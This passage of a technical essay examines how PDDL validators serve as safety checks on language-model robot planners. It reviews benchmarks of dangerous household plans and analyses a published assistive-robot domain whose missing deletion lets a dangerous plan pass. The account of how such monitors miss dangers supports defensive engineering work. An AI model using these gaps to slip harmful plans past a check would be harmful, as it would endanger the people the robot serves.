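| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 48.6 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 47.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

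Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner, with an invalid plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. The share is 28.3% in the abstract and 28.7% in the main text. The larger figure appears to include the invalid plans.

The two DeepSeek rows matter most for a symbolic check. Reasoning before answering almost eliminated invalid plans, but the share of all plans that were dangerous rose from 32.4% to 43.0%. This share rose because more plans were valid, even though a smaller fraction of the valid plans were dangerous. A validator without safety predicates would have accepted every valid plan, so more dangerous plans would have reached the robot.

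Among the 18 open models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, size helped feasibility much more than safety intention. Feasibility ran from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. On average, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility and 4.5 in safety intention. Three proprietary reasoning models reached 71% to 81% in safety intention. Zhang and colleagues could not identify the cause, because the companies publish little about their training and open reasoning models did not reach the same level.

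Some of the dangers are social, as in a task where a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. GPT-5 planned safely on 87% of the tasks with physical dangers but on only 64% of those with dangers such as breaches of privacy or social norms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a burn or a spill causes a change that a sensor can detect, whereas consent and good timing do not. Models also did worse when the safe plan needed more extra steps than the dangerous one.

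When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 points. A robot in a real home has far more irrelevant actions to choose from than one in a benchmark task.

### Doubts about the measure and the labels

Across the 23 models, the safety rate was close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention (R² = 0.99). For DeepSeek with reasoning, the product was 56.5% and the measured rate was 56.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

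That conclusion seems right, but the formula is less surprising than it looks, because safety is by definition feasibility multiplied by the share of valid plans that are safe. When nearly every plan is valid, that share nearly equals safety intention. The formula is less accurate for middling planners. For the largest Llama model, it gives 27.3%, while the measured figure is 21.6%. The table's figures imply that 41% of this model's valid plans avoided the danger, compared with 64% of its invalid ones. A plan that leaves out steps may well leave out the harmful one, and a plan made up entirely of undefined actions would receive the full score for safety intention. Safety intention may therefore be a poor measure of weak planners' awareness of danger.

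Zhang and colleagues checked safety intention on 110,001 model-task pairs and found that it never disagreed with the real outcome of a valid plan. This is weak support, because a valid plan needs no repairs, so the two runs should agree anyway. They also inspected 50 plans by hand, and human judgement matched the automatic label every time. This is better evidence, though the sample is small.

The labels are a larger worry. The raw material came from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and records of injuries treated in American emergency departments. A language model, DeepSeek V3.1, turned each item into a robot task, decided which action was dangerous and under what conditions, and wrote the code. Automatic checks discarded 46% of the 33,728 generated tasks. At least one person reviewed each remaining task, and reviewers rejected about a third of them. These rejections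 were concentrated among tasks based on social norms.

Some doubtful labels remained. In one published example, a robot cleaning a television pours the solution onto a rag, and the benchmark counts this as dangerous because the rag may drip. The approved alternative is to spray the screen directly, but the usual advice is to dampen the cloth and never spray the screen. The benchmark can also wrongly count a plan as safe if it avoids the labelled danger but causes a different one.

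DESPITE also leaves out perception, chance and continuous motion, and its headline figures come from hard tasks rather than typical daily ones. These limits don't make it likely that the true rate of dangerous plans was close to zero. The finding that a model can plan almost perfectly and still overlook many dangers is much more certain than the exact percentages.

### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

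Earlier work had found that models refuse malicious commands more reliably than they carry out ordinary requests safely. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmbodyGuard, a set of 942 household scenarios in PDDL, and tested 13 models on it. Just over half the scenarios contain a malicious command, such as cutting the cable that holds up a television. The others contain an ordinary request with a hidden risk, such as toasting a sandwich still in its flammable wrapper.

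Twelve of the 13 models refused at least 82.8% of the malicious commands, and all 13 accepted every ordinary request. They were much worse at planning, and even the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and complete plan for only 44.75% of the ordinary requests. In 34% of cases, its plan left out a necessary step, such as removing a wrapper.

EmbodyGuard treats the precaution as part of a correct plan, so it reports leaving the wrapper on as a planning error. DESPITE would allow the robot to toast the wrapped sandwich and would add one to the danger count. EmbodyGuard's 34% therefore probably includes both plans that omitted a precaution and plans that omitted an ordinary step, and its results cannot be compared directly with DESPITE's.

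Son and colleagues also asked the models to write the preconditions that would make an action safe. The best average score for agreement with the reference answers was 68 out of 100. Models have improved greatly since o1, but a person should still review every line of the safety preconditions a model drafts.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test of nine models on 243 household tasks. The scenes had an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or an expired potato. A simulator checked preconditions, and a separate rule-based program looked for hazards during and after each plan. Every task had at least one safe solution. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% without a hazard.

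The models were much better at judging single actions. Qwen3-32B correctly classified 92.6% of isolated actions as safe or unsafe, the best result of the nine models, yet at most 31% of its plans were both successful and safe. Both results are possible because a task can involve many hazards. A model that avoided each of 12 independent hazards 92% of the time would avoid all of them on only about 37% of tasks. Some of the hazards were also mild. Most of Gemini's remaining unsafe runs ended with something in an unsafe state, a category that includes open cupboards.

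Written safety guidelines raised Gemini's rate of safe completion from 36% to 67%. Adding examples of safe plans and a chance to revise its own plan raised it to 78%. An engineer who has written safety predicates for the validator should therefore also describe them to the learned planner. The validator would then reject fewer plans, and it would still catch those that break the rules.

The closest evidence on later models is about judging plans, not writing them. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a room and a complete plan, and asked whether carrying it out would be dangerous. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both right about 80% of the time; guessing would score 50%. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task reached 87%.

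That model did much worse on 100 plans chosen to test combinations of steps, judging only 67% of them correctly. In a typical combination, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless given how the room was at the start, but together they can start a fire. A validator tracks the burner from step to step, but it rejects the plan only if someone has written a rule about flammable things near a lit burner. A trained judge may detect the hazard without such a rule.

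### Training planners on a validator's verdicts

Like Shi and colleagues, other teams have trained planners on the verdicts of a symbolic checker. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeGen-LLM*, using four standard planning domains, which involve stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with two grippers and tightening nuts. They added safety rules as PDDL 3 constraints, for example that nothing may stand on a fragile block.

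In training, the models first learned to imitate plans that a classical planner had found and VAL had validated. They then wrote several plans for each problem, and each plan's reward depended on VAL's result. A plan that broke a safety rule scored lower than one that broke a precondition, which scored lower than one that only missed the goal. Plans that went further before failing received partial credit. Fan and colleagues measured this progress against the length of a correct solution, because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing very short plans.

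A 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on 200 new problems from the same domains rose from about 1% to 95.5%. Eight of its nine failed plans violated a precondition, and the other violated a safety rule.

Much of the same team then built a system for small models that can run on a robot's own computer. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept a training problem only if its safety rule made the obvious plan unacceptable and another plan still worked. For example, if a rule requires the robot to tighten one nut before another, the obvious plan must tighten them in the wrong order. Otherwise a model could solve the problem without using the rule.

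The choice of training problems had a large effect. Xu and colleagues trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on plans for problems without safety rules, and 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a safety rule. For a version trained on the selected problems, the figure was 0.8%. After the second stage of training, which used rewards from a validator, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 70.5% to 76% of the test problems. Nearly all their failures were broken preconditions or missed goals.

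SLoSa reverses part of the earlier reward order by scoring a plan that breaks a precondition lower than one that runs but breaks a safety rule. This makes sense when a validator will check for both at run time. On a robot without one, the order seems wrong, because a plan that fails halfway may leave Ana without her tea, while a dangerous plan that runs to the end may scald her.

### Whether a trained planner still needs the check

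Even in its own domains, the best of these models fails often enough to need a validator. With SafeGen-LLM's 95.5% success rate, a robot that made twenty plans a day would average almost one bad plan a day. Fan and colleagues also combined their model with SafePilot, a program that checks each plan and has the model generate another if it fails. Success rose to 97.5%, and SafePilot did not approve the plans that still failed. The same program raised an untrained model only to 25%, so training is still needed to make acceptable plans likely, with the check to stop the rest.

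SLoSa reports similar results on a real robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials, the validator rejected the trained planner's plan 11 times. The arm completed 14 of the 19 accepted plans and failed on the other five because of imprecise placement or limited reach.

Training may also fail to carry over to a new domain. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 examples from ten domains, produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two unseen domains. Using VAL's validation results as a reward sped up training but did not help with the unseen domains. The model was very small, and larger ones may do better. Still, a care home that adds a new operator to its domain cannot assume that a planner trained on the old version will use it correctly, whereas the validator needs only the new domain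 file.

More training on a validator's verdicts won't teach a planner to avoid dangers that the domain doesn't encode. If the domain has no predicate for the temperature of the tea, the model gets the same reward for serving it scalding or lukewarm. The validator also gives both plans the same verdict at run time, so it won't catch the dangerous plans that training failed to discourage.

### What is left for the check to catch

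Invalid plans are much rarer when the model has time to reason. When SLoSa's test required an immediate answer without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a precondition on 73% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 on 55.5%. Yet GPT-5.2, an older model, solved all 96 large block-stacking and gripper problems in a test by Fan and colleagues, taking about 100 seconds for each. GPT-5 solved all 45 nut-tightening problems in a test by Corrêa and colleagues. Results also vary by model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on about 97% of the PlanBench tasks when asked directly, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without a planner's help.

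A robot that runs a small model on board, or that has to respond at once, will still produce many invalid plans, and checking them against an ordinary domain without safety predicates will catch them. A strong model with a minute to think now produces few invalid plans in familiar kinds of task, so checking for them adds little there.

Strong models seem to be much better at following a stated safety rule than at realising that one is needed, although the evidence comes from tasks too different for a strict comparison. In SLoSa, where the prompt stated the safety rules, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 together produced 123 plans that could run from start to finish, and only one broke a rule. In DESPITE, where the model had to work out the danger for itself, between 19% and 52% of the valid plans from the five best planners were dangerous.

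At the rates Gemini 3 Pro showed on DESPITE, about 4 of every 1,000 plans would be invalid and 283 would be dangerous. A validator without safety predicates would reject the invalid plans but accept all the dangerous ones. A validator with predicates for half of the dangers the planner runs into would still accept about 142 dangerous plans, and one with predicates for 90% of them would accept about 28. The number of dangerous plans accepted in each case would be the same even if the planner never produced an invalid plan.

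The estimate for a given coverage is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the domain's author and the planner overlook different things. Authors think of scalds and knives, but strong models also handle those fairly well. Authors and models are both more likely to miss the visitor who should not hear about Ana's medication, or the carer who is asleep in the next room. An engineer can look for such gaps by asking a nurse to read a sample of the plans that the validator accepted. Each dangerous plan the nurse finds points to a missing predicate or an incorrect fact. Rejected plans don't help find these gaps, because they only show that the existing predicates work.

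## Errors in the operators: a published assistive-robot domain examined

Even when a domain has a predicate for every hazard, a dangerous plan can pass the check if one of the operators misdescribes the robot. Any conclusion about the real room depends on five premises, one of which is that the operators are true. A published domain for an assistive robot shows how easily that premise can be false.

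*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) presents GUARDIAN, a monitor for robots that people control with brain signals. The paper's appendix contains GUARDIAN's planning domain, which, like the tea domain, is written in PDDL 1.2 with `:strips` and `:typing`.

### GUARDIAN and its four operators

The user wears electrodes on the scalp and imagines moving the left hand for "grasp", the right hand for "release", the feet for "move to" or the tongue for "rotate". A neural decoder gives each action a probability. GUARDIAN halts the robot if the probabilities are too evenly spread, if electrical noise contaminates the signal, or if the most probable action keeps changing.

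If the signal passes, the program turns the most probable action into a goal, and the planner Fast Downward finds a plan to reach it. The monitor then tests three logical conditions on the plan: that objects are reachable, configurations are safe and transitions are valid. If all three hold, the robot takes the plan's next step.

The domain has four types (robot, location, item and orientation), ten predicates and one operator for each decoded action. `grasp` and `release` work like `pick-up` and `put-down` in the tea domain. `rotate` replaces the robot's orientation with a new one. It requires a fact that permits the rotation and the fact `safe-configuration`, which has no arguments.

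`move_to` requires the destination to be reachable and `safe-configuration` to hold. Its only effect is to add the robot's new location, without deleting the old one, so after one move the recorded state has the robot in two places.

### A cup released over someone's lap

Suppose a person wants a drink and then wants the cup back on the table. The goal is `(item-at cup table)`, and a learned planner produces a plan that omits the trip back. The facts `(reachable lap)` and `(safe-configuration)` hold throughout.

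| Step | Rest of the recorded state | The room |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `(at robot1 table)` `(item-at cup table)` `(empty-handed robot1)` | The cup is on the table. |
| `(grasp robot1 cup table)` | `(at robot1 table)` `(holding robot1 cup)` | The arm holds the cup at the table. |
| `(move_to robot1 lap)` | `(at robot1 table)` `(at robot1 lap)` `(holding robot1 cup)` | The arm holds the cup over the person's lap. |
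| `(release robot1 cup table)` | `(at robot1 table)` `(at robot1 lap)` `(item-at cup table)` `(empty-handed robot1)` | The gripper opens and the cup falls into the lap. |

The validator accepts the plan because `release` requires the robot to be at the table, and that fact is still in the state. The last row assumes that the release routine only opens the gripper. A routine that first moved the arm to the named location would hide the error.

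A classical planner can make the same mistake without a learned planner being involved. Suppose the robot starts at the table and has to fetch the cup from the person's lap. The correct plan has four steps: move to the lap, grasp the cup, move to the table, and release the cup. In GUARDIAN's domain the third step is unnecessary, because the robot is still recorded as being at the table after it moves to the lap. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore have the robot lift the cup and drop it back into the person's lap.

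A missing deletion is hard to notice because it never causes a plan to be rejected. It only leaves extra facts in the state, and these cannot make a plan fail when all preconditions and goals are positive facts, as they are here. Every correct plan therefore still passes, and an engineer who tests the domain on correct plans will see nothing wrong.

The repair is the form that the tea domain uses:

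```
(:action move_to
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from) (valid-transition ?from ?to)
                     (reachable ?to) (safe-configuration))
  :effect (and (at ?r ?to) (not (at ?r ?from))))
```

GUARDIAN's domain declares `valid-transition`, which takes a starting place and a destination, but no operator uses it. It may be left over from a version of `move_to` like this one.

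### Safety predicates that don't protect

The predicate `safe-configuration` is static, meaning that no operator adds or deletes it, so despite its name it doesn't track whether the robot's configuration remains safe. If it were true when the robot set off with an empty gripper, it would stay true even if the robot then picked up a full cup, swung it over the person and turned it upside down.

A missing safety fact blocks `move_to` and `rotate` but not `grasp` or `release`, which have no safety precondition. When perception finds the robot in an unsafe configuration, the domain therefore prevents it from moving away but lets it release whatever it is holding.

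The domain also declares `item-oriented`, for the orientation of an item, but never uses it. Turning the gripper changes the robot's recorded orientation but not the cup's. No operator has spilling as an effect, so in this model a robot can tip a cup without spilling anything. To fix this, an author could split `rotate` into one operator for an empty gripper and another for one holding an item. The second would update the item's orientation and require, for example, that the item is closed.

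Kim and Parker Jones don't explain how the monitor computes its three logical conditions, so the program may test transitions in some way that the domain doesn't show. But anyone who reuses the printed domain for a symbolic check can test only what its operators contain.

### What the experiment measured

GUARDIAN's published results come from recorded brain signals, with no robot. Nine healthy volunteers imagined the four movements in two sessions on different days, for a total of 5,184 trials. Kim and Parker Jones trained four decoders and tested them on later recordings. Accuracy fell from 51–59% in validation to 27–46% in the test, where guessing would score 25%.

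The main result is a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%. Kim's project slides, *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces*, define this as the share of trials in which the monitor either intervened on a wrongly decoded action or let a correctly decoded one run. The rate therefore measures how well the monitor tells right guesses from wrong ones, not whether the robot causes harm. A robot that never moved would drop no cups but would score only 54% to 73%, depending on the decoder, while carrying out a correctly decoded "release" over someone's lap would count as a success.

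The safety rate can rise even as the system gets worse. Over 50 minutes of testing, decoder accuracy fell from 48% to 43% and the share of trials on which the monitor halted the robot rose from 49% to 58%, yet the safety rate increased from 93.8% to 95.2%.

Kim and Parker Jones also define a safety violation as executing an action the user did not intend. They do not report how often this occurred, but it can be calculated from their other figures. EEGNet, the most accurate decoder, was wrong on 54.0% of trials, and the monitor halted on 52.3% and made the wrong decision on 5.8%. Let *w* be the percentage of trials on which the monitor allowed a wrong action and *h* the percentage on which it halted a right one. Then *w* + *h* = 5.8 and *w* − *h* = 54.0 − 52.3 = 1.7, so *w* is about 3.75. The robot would have acted on 47.7% of trials, so about 8% of its actions would have been unintended.

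| Decoder | Accuracy (%) | Halts (% of trials) | Safety rate (%) | Unintended actions (% of actions taken, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46.0 | 52.3 | 94.2 | 7.9 |
| Riemannian | 30.0 | 68.1 | 95.8 | 9.6 |
| Light CNN | 28.0 | 70.4 | 96.3 | 9.0 |
| RealIntent | 27.0 | 71.2 | 97.0 | 8.3 |

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the published numbers are inconsistent. RealIntent was barely better than guessing, and even in its best confidence band it was right only 41% of the time. Yet the table implies it was right on about 92% of the trials the monitor let through. The monitor also checks for noise and rapid changes of mind, but those caused far fewer halts than low confidence did, so it is hard to see how the monitor could have selected the correct guesses so well.

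The settings for the Riemannian decoder cannot produce its result. GUARDIAN mixes this decoder's probabilities half and half with an even spread over the four actions. It computes the normalised entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln 4, which is 0 when one action is certain and 1 for an even spread, and halts if this is 0.75 or more. Even if the decoder is completely certain, the mixture gives one action 62.5% and the others 12.5% each, so the entropy is 0.77. The monitor would therefore halt on every trial, not on the reported 68.1%.

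Other figures in the paper disagree more plainly:

| Result | One figure | The other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rate with confidence alone | 71.4% to 78.2%, when the other checks are removed | at most 56.7% to 70.3%, when the confidence threshold is varied |
| Safety rate on clean signals | 94.2% to 97.0% in the main results | 36.5% in the noise test |
| Loss from removing the logical check | 2.1 to 2.9 points as printed | 1.7 to 4.7 points by subtraction |
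| *t* statistic in the noise test | 3.283 as printed | 9.86 from the formula beside it |

Some of these errors may be misprints. Together they make the safety rate weak evidence even for what it is meant to measure, at least until someone reruns the experiment.

### A valid plan for an unintended action

Suppose the robot's gripper is holding a cup for the user, who imagines moving their feet to mean "move to", but the decoder picks "release". The program turns that into a goal, and Fast Downward finds a valid plan, which is to open the gripper. The symbolic check accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the plan reaches its goal. But that goal came from the decoder's mistake, and no fact in the domain represents what the user wanted.

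The check can catch a wrong action only if that action is impossible in the current state. At any moment the gripper is either empty, which rules out "release", or full, which rules out "grasp". If the user always intends something possible and the decoder's errors fall evenly on the other three actions, one error in three is impossible and the other two are valid actions that the user didn't ask for.

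GUARDIAN has even less to gain from its logical check, because Fast Downward has already built the plan from the same domain. A sound planner never violates a precondition, so checking the preconditions again should find nothing. This fits the results, in which logical violations were the least common reason for a halt and removing the logical check lowered performance by only a few points. However, Kim and Parker Jones attribute 12% of the monitor's failures to invalid plans that the check missed. At a failure rate of 5.8%, that is about 0.7% of trials.

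More accurate decoding would help. The slides also cover NOIR 2.0, a related system in which people direct a robot with brain signals. Its decoder identified the intended skill 61% of the time, up from 42% in the first version. At that accuracy, a user would still have to confirm each choice before the robot moves.

### Looking for suspicious predicates

*LODGE* (2025) notes that planning domains are difficult to write correctly, even for people. A short program can find some of the errors without running any plan. *LLMs for AI planning* (Patil, 2024) lists several kinds of fault in domain files, including invalid parameters and "immutable predicates", which apparently means static predicates, such as `safe-configuration`.

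The program only needs to list where each predicate appears:

| Pattern | GUARDIAN's domain | Tea domain |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, but in no operator | `valid-transition`, `item-oriented` | none |
| Required, but never added or deleted | `reachable`, `valid-rotation`, `safe-configuration` | `connected`, `beside`, `ready` |
| Added, but never deleted | `at` | `lidded`, `has` |

An entry in this table needs checking but isn't necessarily an error. The tea domain never deletes `lidded` because its robot cannot take lids off, and it never deletes `has` because Ana keeps her tea. Never deleting `at` is an error, since a robot that arrives somewhere has left somewhere else. Never deleting `ready` may also be an error, since Ana may lie back down.

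### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that holds in every state the operators can reach. One example is "The robot is in exactly one place", which an author can test without listing the states. For each operator, the author counts the robot locations it adds and the robot locations it both requires and deletes. If both counts are zero, the action leaves the robot's location unchanged, and if both are one, it replaces one location with another. In either case, a state with exactly one location leads to another such state, so the invariant holds throughout if it holds at the start.

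In the tea domain, `move` requires and deletes `(robot-at ?r ?from)` and adds `(robot-at ?r ?to)`, and no other operator affects the robot's location. GUARDIAN's `move_to` adds one location and deletes none, so it fails the test.

The same count works for other families of facts. In GUARDIAN's domain, three properties always hold if they hold at the start: the gripper is either empty or holding one item, each item is either at one location or in the gripper, and the robot has one orientation. The error is confined to one operator, which is typical of a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

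Fast Downward searches for such invariants automatically, because they let it store states more compactly. When it finds that a robot is always in exactly one place, it replaces the location facts with a single variable that has one value per place. If it produces several yes-or-no variables for the robot's location instead, an operator is probably missing a deletion.

Invariants show only whether the operators are consistent with each other. The version of `rotate` that tips a cup without spilling it breaks none of the invariants above, and a version of `serve` without the lid precondition would break no invariant about locations or grippers. To find such errors, someone has to state what the domain should forbid.

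### Test plans that must fail

A domain author can keep a set of test plans and check them after every change to the domain, as programmers do with software tests. Some of the plans should pass, but those that should fail are more useful, because users soon get annoyed when a domain rejects good plans, while nothing alerts them when it accepts bad ones.

A good test fails for exactly one reason. For `serve`, a single change to the accepted four-step tea plan, or to its problem file, isolates each precondition:

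| Precondition of `serve` | Change | Fact that should be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the place | leave out `move` | `(robot-at robot1 bedside)` |
| The place is beside the person | leave out `move` and serve in the kitchen | `(beside kitchen ana)` |
| The drink is in the gripper | leave out `pick-up` | `(holding robot1 tea)` |
| The lid is on | leave out `fit-lid` | `(lidded tea)` |
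| The person is ready | remove `(ready ana)` from `:init` | `(ready ana)` |

The author should check that the missing fact the validator reports matches the one in the table. Otherwise, a plan that fails because of a misspelt name would look like a successful test.

The author should also check the tests by deleting one precondition from a copy of the domain and running them again. At least one plan that used to fail should now pass. If none does, no test covers that precondition, and somebody could later delete it by accident without noticing. The five operators of the tea domain have 16 preconditions in total, so checking every precondition takes 16 altered copies and a few seconds of computing.

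Deletions need tests too. To test one, the author follows the action with another that requires the deleted fact:

```
(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)
(move robot1 kitchen bedside)
(put-down robot1 tea kitchen)    ; must fail: the robot has left the kitchen
```

With the goal `(item-at tea kitchen)`, this plan fails at the third step in the tea domain. The validator accepts the equivalent plan in GUARDIAN's domain, the one that drops the cup.

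An author who doesn't think of such a test can still find the error by leaving out one step of a plan at a time and checking the rest. In the four-step plan for fetching a cup from someone's lap, the robot cannot grasp the cup without the first move, has nothing to release without the grasp, and never gets the cup onto the table without the release. But in GUARDIAN's domain the plan still passes without the move back to the table. Sometimes a step is unnecessary, so a person has to look at each shortened plan that passes, which takes a few minutes for plans of four to ten steps.

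### Comparing two domains

All these tests depend on what their author thought of. A second person who writes a domain from the same written description of the robot, without seeing the first domain, will probably make different mistakes. A planner can then find plans with each domain, and a validator can check those plans against the other domain.

Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, in *ALPSBench*, used this method in 2026 to grade domains that language models had written, with a hand-written domain as the reference. When both domains yield a plan, there are four possible results:

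| Plan from the new domain is valid in the reference | Plan from the reference is valid in the new domain | Verdict on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the two agree on these plans |
| yes | no | too restrictive |
| no | yes | too permissive |
| no | no | incompatible |

GUARDIAN's `move_to` would be classified as too permissive. The original domain's three-step plan for fetching the cup would be invalid in the repaired domain, but the repaired domain's four-step plan would be valid in the original once a program had removed the extra starting-place argument from each move.

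Renaming and dropping arguments in this way takes real work, since two authors rarely choose the same predicates and parameters. The operators' names and parameters have to match, or a program has to translate between them. The predicates can differ, because a plan contains only operators and objects. The comparison is useful even if neither domain is correct, because any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if both authors forget that tea can spill, both domains will accept plans that spill it.

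### Operators written by language models

Language models can now write planning domains in seconds, and the results usually look right. ALPSBench tests them on 24 new domains, handwritten so that no model could have seen them in training. Each model was given the types, the predicates and a description of each action, and had to write the operators. With a syntax checker reporting errors, the models produced readable files for nearly all the easy domains and about 70% of the hard ones.

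Far fewer of the files described the domain correctly. For the 16 easy and medium domains, Tantakoun and colleagues generated up to 100 plans for each problem from both the new domain and the reference, and required every plan to be valid in both. GPT-5-mini did best, with 5 of the 16 domains passing. On the hard domains, where they checked one plan in each direction, the best model's domains matched the reference on about a third of the problems. The most common fault was operators that permitted too much, usually because preconditions were missing.

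For a symbolic check, that is the worst kind of fault, because the robot goes on to carry out the bad plan.

Language models are only partly reliable at proofreading operators. Tantakoun and colleagues planted errors in the eight medium domains and tested whether models could find them. On yes-or-no questions, the models were right 83% of the time about wrongly added facts but only 70.5% of the time about removed facts. People also find omissions hard to spot, because there is nothing on the page to look at. When asked whether there was an error, what kind it was and which fact was responsible, the best model got 75% right. The nine models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones probably do better.

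A model that can run tools also does better than one that writes the file in a single attempt. In PDDLCoder, a system by Laule and colleagues, a language model writes a domain and a problem file, runs a parser and a planner on them, and revises them up to 50 times. A second model, without access to the PDDL, checks the resulting plan for steps that make no sense, such as moving a ring from under another ring. Laule and colleagues then ran each final plan in a separate simulation that the system had no access to. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 74.5% when models wrote plans directly. Three of the four test domains are well-known planning puzzles, so versions of them may have been in the models' training data.

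That result concerns domains used to generate plans, which have to be right only about the plans that the planner picks. A symbolic check is harder because the domain has to be right about every plan that a learned planner might propose. The simulation did not test whether these domains would reject a bad plan.

Feedback from a planner can make a domain worse, because it mostly pushes a model toward edits that produce a plan. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery problem in which a model omitted a connection between two places. The planner found no plan, and its feedback led the model to add the missing fact, which was the correct repair. But if Ana's tea has no lid and the robot has run out of lids, there should be no plan. A model that keeps editing until one appears could delete the lid precondition.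 An engineer who uses such a loop should lock the safety preconditions or, after every edit, rerun the plans that must fail.

Many of these systems rely on a second language model to judge whether the result matches the task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, checked 24 such judgements of problem files by hand. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with the human reviewers in 13 cases, about as often as random guessing would. It accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task. The sample is tiny, and the model is small and old.

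### Operators learned from demonstrations

Operators can also come from recordings of a robot at work. For *UniDomain*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) processed 12,393 videos of robot arms handling objects. A vision-language model compared key frames from each video and wrote an operator for each change it detected. Merging these operators produced a domain with 3,137 operators and 2,875 predicates.

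Ye and colleagues kept a small domain from a video only if it passed two tests. A planner had to solve at least three of five test problems written by a language model, and another language model had to find nothing physically absurd in the plan for the hardest problem solved. Both tests favour domains that produce sensible plans, and neither includes a plan that the domain should reject. On 100 new household tasks, the method completed up to 58% more than the best competing system. This is impressive for a robot that has to find a plan, but it is little evidence that the operators would reject a bad plan from another source.

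Carrying out the plan gives a better test of the operators. Kamale and Berenson's system, which writes a domain from a single demonstration, runs the resulting plan in simulation and compares each action's preconditions and effects with camera images and object positions. This comparison would stop the cup plan before `release`, because the arm is visibly no longer at the table. The system completed 93.3% of its tasks as demonstrated, compared with 78.3% for a vision-language model that planned directly.

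None of these methods proves anything about the operators. An older and simpler idea, safe action-model learning, does. It starts from recordings of successful actions, each with the full set of facts before and after, and follows three rules:

1. Every fact that was true before all recorded uses of an action becomes a precondition.
2. Every fact that was false before all of them must also be false before the robot may take the action. In typed STRIPS, this takes an opposite predicate.
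3. A fact that appeared during any recorded use becomes an added effect, and a fact that disappeared becomes a deleted one.

Any plan that is valid in the learned domain is then valid in the true one. The robot could carry out an action only when its true preconditions held, so they held in every recording, and the first rule keeps them all. The learned effects are also correct. If a fact was sometimes true and sometimes false before the action, the recordings show what the action does to it in both cases. If it was always true or always false, the first two rules allow the action only when the fact has that value, and the recordings cover that case. Each learned action is therefore possible in the true domain and leads to the same state, so by induction the whole plan is valid there.

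However, a domain learned this way starts out far too strict. If the robot's gripper was empty in every recorded drive, an empty gripper becomes a precondition of `move`, and the validator rejects every plan for carrying tea. One recording of a drive with a cup in the gripper removes that precondition. The learned operators become more permissive only as new recordings are added, whereas a language model's operators tend to start out too permissive.

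The proof holds only if the recordings are accurate, actions always have the same effects, and the predicates cover everything those effects depend on. Household robots meet none of these conditions perfectly. The guarantee also covers only whether the robot can carry out the plan. If every recorded cup had a lid, `lidded` becomes a precondition of `serve` even if nobody thought of scalds. But a single recording of the robot handing over an open cup without burning anyone would remove that precondition, and the learned domain would accept the plan that serves Ana's tea without a lid.

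## When the recorded facts do not match the room

The theorem about accepted plans applies to Ana's bedroom only if the facts in `:init` are true there. The validator cannot check whether they are, because it has no other information about the room. Roboticists use the word "grounding" for linking a symbol such as `lidded` to what sensors measure.

### From measurements to facts

The facts in the tea problem come from several sources, each with its own typical mistakes.

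| Fact | Likely source | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` | position on a map | the robot is in the doorway |
| `(gripper-empty robot1)` | finger position and force | the gripper holds something too thin to register |
| `(item-at tea kitchen)` | camera | the cup is somebody else's |
| `(unlidded tea)` | camera | a clear lid is invisible from above |
| `(connected kitchen bedside)` | map made at installation | a chair now blocks the way |
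| `(ready ana)` | camera, or asking Ana | she is upright but not expecting a drink |

To get facts from a camera image, a typical program has a vision model list the objects in the image and matches them to the names in the problem file. It then turns each possible fact into a question, such as "Does the cup have a lid?", and writes the fact into `:init` if the model's answer is yes.

The model may miss an object, such as a child standing behind a chair. It may find the objects but get their relation wrong, as when it mistakes a saucer on top of the cup for a lid. Its answer can also be right about the image but out of date by the time the robot acts, for example if Ana has since lain back down. Some facts can't be seen in an image, such as whether a carer has checked the tea, so the robot needs a record of the check.

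### The closed-world assumption and the wording of safety facts

The closed-world assumption, which treats every missing fact as false, works well for a puzzle whose author has listed every true fact. In a home, a fact may be missing because it is false, because the camera was pointing elsewhere or because nobody thought to ask, and the validator treats it as false in all three cases. When perception misses a fact, whether a plan passes a safety check can therefore depend on how the condition is worded.

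Suppose the robot has to put a knife on a table. The domain's author can forbid this when a child is near, or require that the table be clear of people:

```
; danger recorded as a fact
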